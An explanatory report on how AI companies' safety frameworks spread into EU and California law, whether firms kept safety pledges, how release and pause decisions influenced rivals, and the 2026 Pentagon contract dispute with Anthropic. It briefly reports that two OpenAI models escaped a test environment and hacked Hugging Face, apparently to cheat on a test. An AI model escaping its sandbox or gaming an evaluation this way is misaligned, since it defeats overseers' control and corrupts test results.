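| Security of model weights | Protection against most attackers | 11 of 12 | Meta's strictest level goes as far as is "commercially practicable" | Naver |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Withdraw the model if safeguards fall short | 9 of 12 | OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
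| Conditions for halting development | Pause training until security is good enough | 8 of 12 | NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Oversight | Roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures | 12 of 12, counting any kind | OpenAI has an internal advisory group that its leaders can overrule | None |

Some companies' safety frameworks are too similar for the resemblance to be chance. Anthropic's weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's threshold refers to "novices" with a basic relevant background, Microsoft's to someone with a scientific or technical education, and that of G42, an Emirati company, to someone with introductory biology.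 Anthropic's original policy also called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power. Naver tests every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

The companies shared advisers, so this does not prove that each one worked from Anthropic's text. METR offers companies example drafts, and SaferAI, the group behind Stelling and colleagues' study, helped write G42's framework. G42 also relies on other companies' testing. It presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on public tests than an outside model that is clearly below that threshold.

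Cohere, a Canadian company, departed furthest from the original framework. Its own covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and it dismisses the risk of self-replicating AI because it considers the research immature. xAI set numerical limits. Its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can easily check such figures, but the limit on dishonesty is lax.

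METR counts these limits as capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's final version, published in August 2025, left out the more specific thresholds that were in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, had exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

All 12 companies describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight, and say they will update their policies, but fewer say when they would stop. The American directive on autonomous weapons spread in much the same way, as others adopted its vocabulary more widely than its procedure for approving a weapon.

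### How company policies became law

When the companies signed in Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the pledge, as Tech Monitor reported. The European Union and California wrote rules built around the companies' frameworks the following year.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, completed in July 2025, which obliges them to send a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The code turns the companies' capability thresholds into "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable. It calls for tests that bring out a model's full abilities through fine-tuning and better prompts, techniques that Anthropic and Microsoft had already described in their policies. It also adopts the companies' condition for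 stopping, since signatories "will only proceed" with a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must cover thresholds (which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds"), safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights, all of which company policies already covered. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

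California also changed what it borrowed. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's 2023 examples of catastrophic harm were far larger. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Larger developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

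SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its approach and follow it, so a company that promises less has less to violate. METR matches features of the companies' frameworks to legal text, and it finds a passage on halting development in the EU code but none in SB 53. A company can also separate its legal duties from its broader promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues considered the policy more comprehensive. If California enforced only the compliance framework, any further commitments in the policy would remain voluntary.

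An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called its wording "ambiguous".

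That July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI disclosed the incident even though it fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Whether companies kept their promises

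AI companies had a poor early record of keeping voluntary promises. At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI safety institute the agreed access by late April 2024.

The most systematic check covers an older set of promises, made to the White House by 15 companies in 2023 and by Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights from theft, the average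 was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

Earlier signatories tended to do better, but Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and some of the later companies do little model development and so have few weights to protect. The method doesn't count anything a company does in private, an omission that matters most for security. It also can't show that the promises changed anything, because a company might have taken the same steps without promising to.

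The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers began in 2023, uses 100 yes-or-no questions to measure how much developers disclose about their models. Developers averaged 37 points in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025, although the questions and the mix of companies had changed by then. IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95 points, despite having no framework for severe risks, so a company can be open about its models without having a plan for their dangers.

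Two other studies allow a comparison of early and late adopters. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | First framework | Text score, 2025 | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
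|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | C | C |
| Naver | June 2024 | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | C- | D+ |
| G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere | 2025 | 24%, 18%, 18%, 16%, 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
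| xAI | August 2025 (draft in February) | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None | None | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | None | None | F | F |

The framework texts of the two companies that published in 2023 score far higher than the rest. Among the others, the average score differs little by year of adoption, at 14 per cent for the three frameworks from 2024 and 17 per cent for the seven from 2025. The panel's grades fall more steadily from early adopters to late ones, but they cover only five of the 12 companies with frameworks.

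Something other than an early start may explain the high scores. Anthropic has had more time to revise its policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it. Both leaders also specialise in frontier models and employ many safety researchers, whereas NVIDIA mainly sells chips.

A framework is also weak evidence of conduct. Grok 4 came out without the published test results that xAI's framework had promised. In the 2026 index, xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba overall, although it had a framework and they did not. (The index attributes those two companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation.)

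### Does a careful leader pull the others up?

Anthropic expected its policy to influence its rivals. A company that must pause until it has adequate safeguards has a commercial reason to develop them. If every leading developer accepted the same rule, the first to develop those safeguards could also be the first to train the next model. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) hoped that this would create a "race to the top". A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that AI risk management should be "exportable".

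Stelling and colleagues suggest that a leading company can also help by making a specific promise, because other companies then find it harder to call that promise impractical and regulators can point to it as an example. The legal record fits this fairly well, since lawmakers in Brussels and California could require frameworks that leading companies already had.

The evidence that rivals improved is weaker. Most companies did not copy the better practices available to them. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. The gap was widest for governance, where such a framework would score 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

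Anthropic's argument also depends on the pause being binding. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, with Anthropic doing so in February 2026. One of its reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That criticism implies that the leader does influence other companies, as Anthropic claimed, but that in this case it weakened their safety frameworks.

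Critics also object that a leading company whose policy becomes the model can choose which dangers count. The early frameworks focused on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself or escapes control, and SB 53 covers largely the same risks. One member of the 2026 panel complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" at a time when families were suing AI companies over suicides. But California also acted on harms outside the companies' list, passing a separate law on companion chatbots in 2025.

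A leader might also use the rules to burden its competitors. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company specialising in AI control systems, warning that the costs of such rules could become a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI itself had told the governor in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young ones often could not.

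It is fair to worry that the rules will protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but for now the law gives developers with revenue below $500 million lighter duties and does not require them to publish a framework. OpenAI also made its request a month after its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which gave it reasons to want better monitoring and to look responsible. Kimura himself thought the new rules might both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary.

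Governments have begun to make some of the judgments that the frameworks left to companies. Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models. The strictest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would require models to meet government safety standards and have government evaluators test them inside the companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

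## How one company's release decisions change what rivals release

Decisions to release a model or hold it back are a better test of a company's influence on rivals than safety frameworks, which mostly concern models that do not exist yet and whose wording rivals can easily copy. A release decision costs money and has a known date, so researchers can check whether rivals changed their plans soon afterwards and what reasons they gave.

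### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages until November, hoping that other researchers would think harder about publishing such work. Few other developers followed its example. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, and Salesforce released a model of similar size the following month.

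OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 had far more effect. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had largely kept it from the public, partly because mistakes could damage its reputation. Anthropic had finished an early version of its own model, Claude, that summer and also held it back. Google announced a public chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic released Claude after 104 days. Both companies could already build a chatbot, but competition from ChatGPT gave them more to lose by waiting, and so spread the practice of releasing chatbots to the public.

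### What followed DeepSeek's release

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best released model on several mathematics and coding tests, and its licence let anyone use or change it. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in one day.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the competition that day and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Three days before DeepSeek released R1, however, he had already promised OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, for around the end of January, so its release on 31 January is poor evidence that OpenAI hurried. Altman's answers in a public question session on Reddit that day are better evidence of R1's influence. He credited R1 with persuading OpenAI to show users more of its models' reasoning, which the company began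 doing within a week. He also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the highest priority.

OpenAI announced on 31 March that it would publish an open-weight model. It postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights once they were out. On 5 August, 197 days after DeepSeek released R1, it published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman presented them as an American foundation for other people's products. Unlike DeepSeek, which had given away its best model, OpenAI kept its best models closed. Meta and Alibaba had also been publishing strong open-weight models for some time, so DeepSeek was not the only influence.

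Baidu, a Chinese search company, reacted faster. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models. On 14 February, 25 days after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu said it would publish the weights of its next generation of models, and it did so on 30 June. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that giving away the best models greatly helps adoption. Executives seldom credit a rival so openly. Baidu's later ERNIE 5.0, however, is closed.

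### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies have safety rules that take rivals' conduct into account. In the April revision of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had actually changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the provision.

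Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found versions of this exception in the frameworks of six companies. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to apply whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote 112 days later that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's provision came six months after Anthropic's change. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their first frameworks in February 2025, also measured danger partly against what was already available.

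The exception therefore spread from Anthropic's policy to the policies of its two main rivals about as fast as the frameworks had. However, none of the later companies cited Anthropic, and all had the same commercial reason to want an exception. Google DeepMind removed its sentence in September 2025 but kept a provision allowing weaker security for models no more capable than poorly secured public ones.

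These clauses assume that a safeguard achieves little if a malicious user can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues think this holds less often than it seems. A company would have to measure a rival's model accurately and know about safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. The malicious user would have to know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The argument is even weaker for accidents, because bad medical advice harms more people if more companies' models give it. If two models each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent.

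The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents the opposing argument that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others do not keep to it. But a standard that moves with rivals can let risk build up through small changes. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5 per cent, it ends up 28 per cent higher.

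On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and divided its policy into plans it would carry out regardless of rivals and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reversed the company's starting point. Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now promises less and will do more if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards it already had in place.

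An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's other reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had moved slowly on safety, and that no company could meet the highest security standard alone. Yet Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it most feared, pausing while careless rivals pressed on, had not yet arisen. It was therefore reacting to what it expected rivals to do rather than copying a release of theirs.

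Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many observers saw the policy change as a broken promise. Williams and Freund were less troubled, because an exception in the old policy had already made the promise to pause conditional, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They worried more that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

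There is little sign so far that any rival followed Anthropic's change. The rival clauses at Google DeepMind and OpenAI came about a year before it, so they cannot be responses to it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but it was adding precautions, and it cited its own models' attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of its next model as the reasons. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that competition is breaking down voluntary rules at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That may be true even if none of them copied another in weakening its rules.

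### When a leader can afford caution

Anthropic's new policy still commits it to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. The second is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It will then wait until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

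*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

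Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 and an enmity of 0.8, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by 0.4, so if it chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.4. The follower's AI would then work with roughly that probability. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 0.2 when the leader's AI works, or 0.2s on average. The follower stays back only if s − 0.4 is no greater than 0.2s, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.5 if it wants to stay ahead. At that level the leader wins, but the threat of being overtaken has led it to accept a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

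In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.8 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

A leader can therefore be fully cautious only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between rivals. Reducing their hostility to each other's success helps as much as lengthening the lead.

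More surprisingly, the teams would be safer if they knew less. Keep the enmity at 0.8, let capabilities range from 0 to 2, and suppose that neither team knows even its own. Each then has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 loses 0.005 on average from the extra risk of disaster. The same cut raises its chance of winning by 0.005, but winning is worth only 0.8 more than losing, so it gains 0.004. Neither team cuts, and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows its own capability, the average risk rises to 27 per cent, and if both know everything, it is 35 per cent. (Full knowledge is not always the most dangerous case. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, it can be safer than teams knowing only their own position.)

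Every product launch and published test score gives rivals some of this knowledge. American companies learned from DeepSeek's release that their lead was smaller than many had assumed. In November 2026, OpenAI published how its models' scores on predicting text had changed over time, to help establish a common measure of progress, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In this model, such openness on its own could make the race more dangerous, but it helps if the companies also use the measure to enforce an agreed limit.

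The model assumes one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, whereas companies release AI systems every few months and can learn from failures. It also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. Later papers disagree about how strong the pressure to race is. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race for fear of coming second, however large the shared catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a player's own interests, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Even if that is right, a leader still has to worry about a rival who believes otherwise.

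### Whether rivals copy restraint

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported. About 200 selected partners received access, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. Anthropic later offered two models, selling Fable to the general public with stronger safeguards and reserving Mythos for approved users.

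On 1 September, OpenAI similarly said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. This came about five months after Anthropic's decision, mostly because OpenAI had nothing to withhold sooner. It concluded only on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and announced the limits 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the stronger safeguards to the company's own framework, under which Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

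The US government's actions may also explain why OpenAI restricted Astra. In June the government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models. defence-industry.eu's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* cites unofficial sources as saying that Anthropic had refused a request to temporarily disable one of them. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, complained that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Any developer about to release a similar model would have noticed the restrictions. OpenAI may also have learned from Anthropic's scheme, but it would probably have restricted Astra without that example.

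After customers complained about refusals, Anthropic moved the other way in the same week and released versions of Fable and Mythos that interrupted users less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that interruptions fell by 85 per cent for medical and biological questions and by about 60 per cent for some users' cybersecurity work. Z.ai did not adopt restricted access, and published the weights of GLM-5.3, the model that built working attacks on Firefox.

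OpenAI also slowed down on its own. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays are some evidence against the view that no company can pause alone, although two weeks is short. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

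No rival appears to have paused or shelved a model in response to either decision, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. There was some support for a coordinated slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of these and other leading developers had asked the US government in July to help build the tools for one. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone could lose ground. Anthropic had given much the same argument nine months earlier for dropping its promise to pause.

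The two companies did both hold back over cryptography. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) had described two new attacks in detail, but neither threatened systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They continued the research, arguing that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Since the companies acted together and in close consultation with the US government, neither can be said to have copied the other.

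### Which decisions found followers

Leaving out the joint statement, this history offers eight decisions to compare.

| Decision | Type | First similar move by a rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | Cautious | Little imitation | None |
| ChatGPT's launch, 2022 | Permissive | Google announced a chatbot | 68 days |
| Anthropic's wider exception for rivals' conduct, 2024 | Permissive | Google DeepMind's clause | 112 days |
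| DeepSeek-R1's open weights, 2025 | Permissive | Baidu promised open weights | 25 days |
| Anthropic's dropped pause commitment, February 2026 | Permissive | None clear | None |
| Limited access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cautious | OpenAI limited Astra | About 5 months |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Cautious | None clear | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Cautious | None clear | None |

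Rivals followed three of the four permissive decisions and one of the four cautious ones, and they followed the permissive ones faster. The evidence of influence is also stronger for the permissive decisions, because Altman and Li both credited DeepSeek, while OpenAI did not credit Anthropic for the limits on Astra.

The sample is only eight well-known cases, mostly involving the same companies. If rivals had followed four of the eight at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. By 5 December 2026, OpenAI's pause had been public for 109 days and the shelving of GPT-6.1 for 68, so rivals could still follow either decision. The record also over-represents permissive decisions, because launches are public and a company that holds a model back may never tell anyone.

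Still, there is good reason to expect the difference to be real, because a permissive release takes customers from companies that wait, while a cautious one gives rivals a chance to win customers. In 2026 OpenAI adopted its strictest measures after finding dangerous abilities or behaviour in its own models, which gave it reason to act regardless of what Anthropic had done.

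## How government contracts spread one set of terms across AI companies

AI companies watch one another when they decide what to release, but on military work the Pentagon, as a customer, has influenced them more than any rival has. In 2026 it told all its AI suppliers to accept an "any lawful use" clause, and it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing. Google and OpenAI had already given up their broadest limits on military work.

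### Limits that companies dropped

Google joined Project Maven in 2017, using machine learning to identify objects in images for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and Google let the contract lapse. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) cites the contract as an example of tension between a technology company's staff and its managers. In June 2018 Google published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The programme continued after Google withdrew, and Palantir now supplies the Maven system.

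OpenAI loosened its limits before Google did. In January 2024 it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) describes the deletion as silent. Google removed its list of forbidden uses in February 2025, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead a global competition over AI. The executives did not mention OpenAI, and both companies had the same commercial reason to want government work.

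In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each over two years (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents in which the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

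Anthropic had no objection to most of this. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work.

### From a contract term to a blacklisting

The fullest public account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the original contract had no such clause and that such explicit language is unusual in defence contracts. Anthropic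 agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned this request to one supplier into a general rule when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. By mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop their own usage limits for the military's unclassified systems.

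Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile trading draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to serve national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both essential and too dangerous to use.

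Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

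On 1 May the Pentagon announced that seven companies had accepted "any lawful use" in classified settings. Claw Times, a minor news site drawing on The Guardian, lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. In September Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A month later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted that it had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude date from March, so Michael's figure is the better guide to how far the change has gone, although it doesn't measure how well the new models work.

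### What each version permits

The companies that signed in May have not published their classified contracts. OpenAI released extracts from its own in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.

| Text | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | Bans mass surveillance | Bans "lethal autonomous warfare" | Allows most military and intelligence work |
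| Hegseth's memo, 9 January | Allows whatever is lawful | Allows whatever is lawful | "any lawful use" |
| OpenAI's contract, 27 February | Bans "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | Bans independent direction of weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | "all lawful purposes" |
| OpenAI's additions, 2 March | System "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" | No change | No change |
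| Disputed OpenAI document | No public wording | No public wording | Models with "minimal refusal rates" |

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. On weapons, its contract adds little to the rules the Pentagon already had. Its weapons ban applies only where another rule requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. If senior officials approved a fully autonomous weapon under that directive, OpenAI's clause would not obviously forbid its use.

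OpenAI also says that its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so that looser rules in future would not loosen the contract. The published extract supports this only in part. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons, but gives no date in the sentence about human control. Trump has since ordered a revision of the directive.

The wording on surveillance improved between February and March. The Pentagon has bought Americans' phone location data without warrants, and its lawyers considered that legal. A clause allowing any lawful use would therefore let it use an AI model to search the data for one person's movements. OpenAI's March additions prohibit "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with data bought commercially, which seems to rule that search out. They are less clear about an analyst who tracks a foreign suspect through the same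 data and collects the movements of thousands of Americans in the process. US intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and have long treated it as legal.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the additions mattered. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard compiling dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance". In a report reproduced by the site techyes, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to similar criticism by saying that the Pentagon could not use the system to analyse Americans' data in bulk. The full contract might settle the point, but OpenAI has declined to release it.

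OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. Anthropic had written limits but could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, controls its safety filters and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract doesn't provide. The lack of an onboard model is an obstacle for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but not for software that recommends targets to officers at a headquarters. The filters help only if OpenAI is willing to block something the Pentagon calls lawful, and Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the military used the technology.

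A document released under freedom of information law suggests that the Pentagon wanted weaker filters on OpenAI's models, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI agreed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the document as a contract modification calling for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final text. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase when the Pentagon proposed it, and the Pentagon denies that the phrase is in any of its active contracts with the company. The matching passage in the 27 February contract might show whether OpenAI agreed, but the government blacked it out.

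### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, one of which allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, and it has won in one and lost in the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under a 2010 procurement law, which defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a military system. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's own rules required its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

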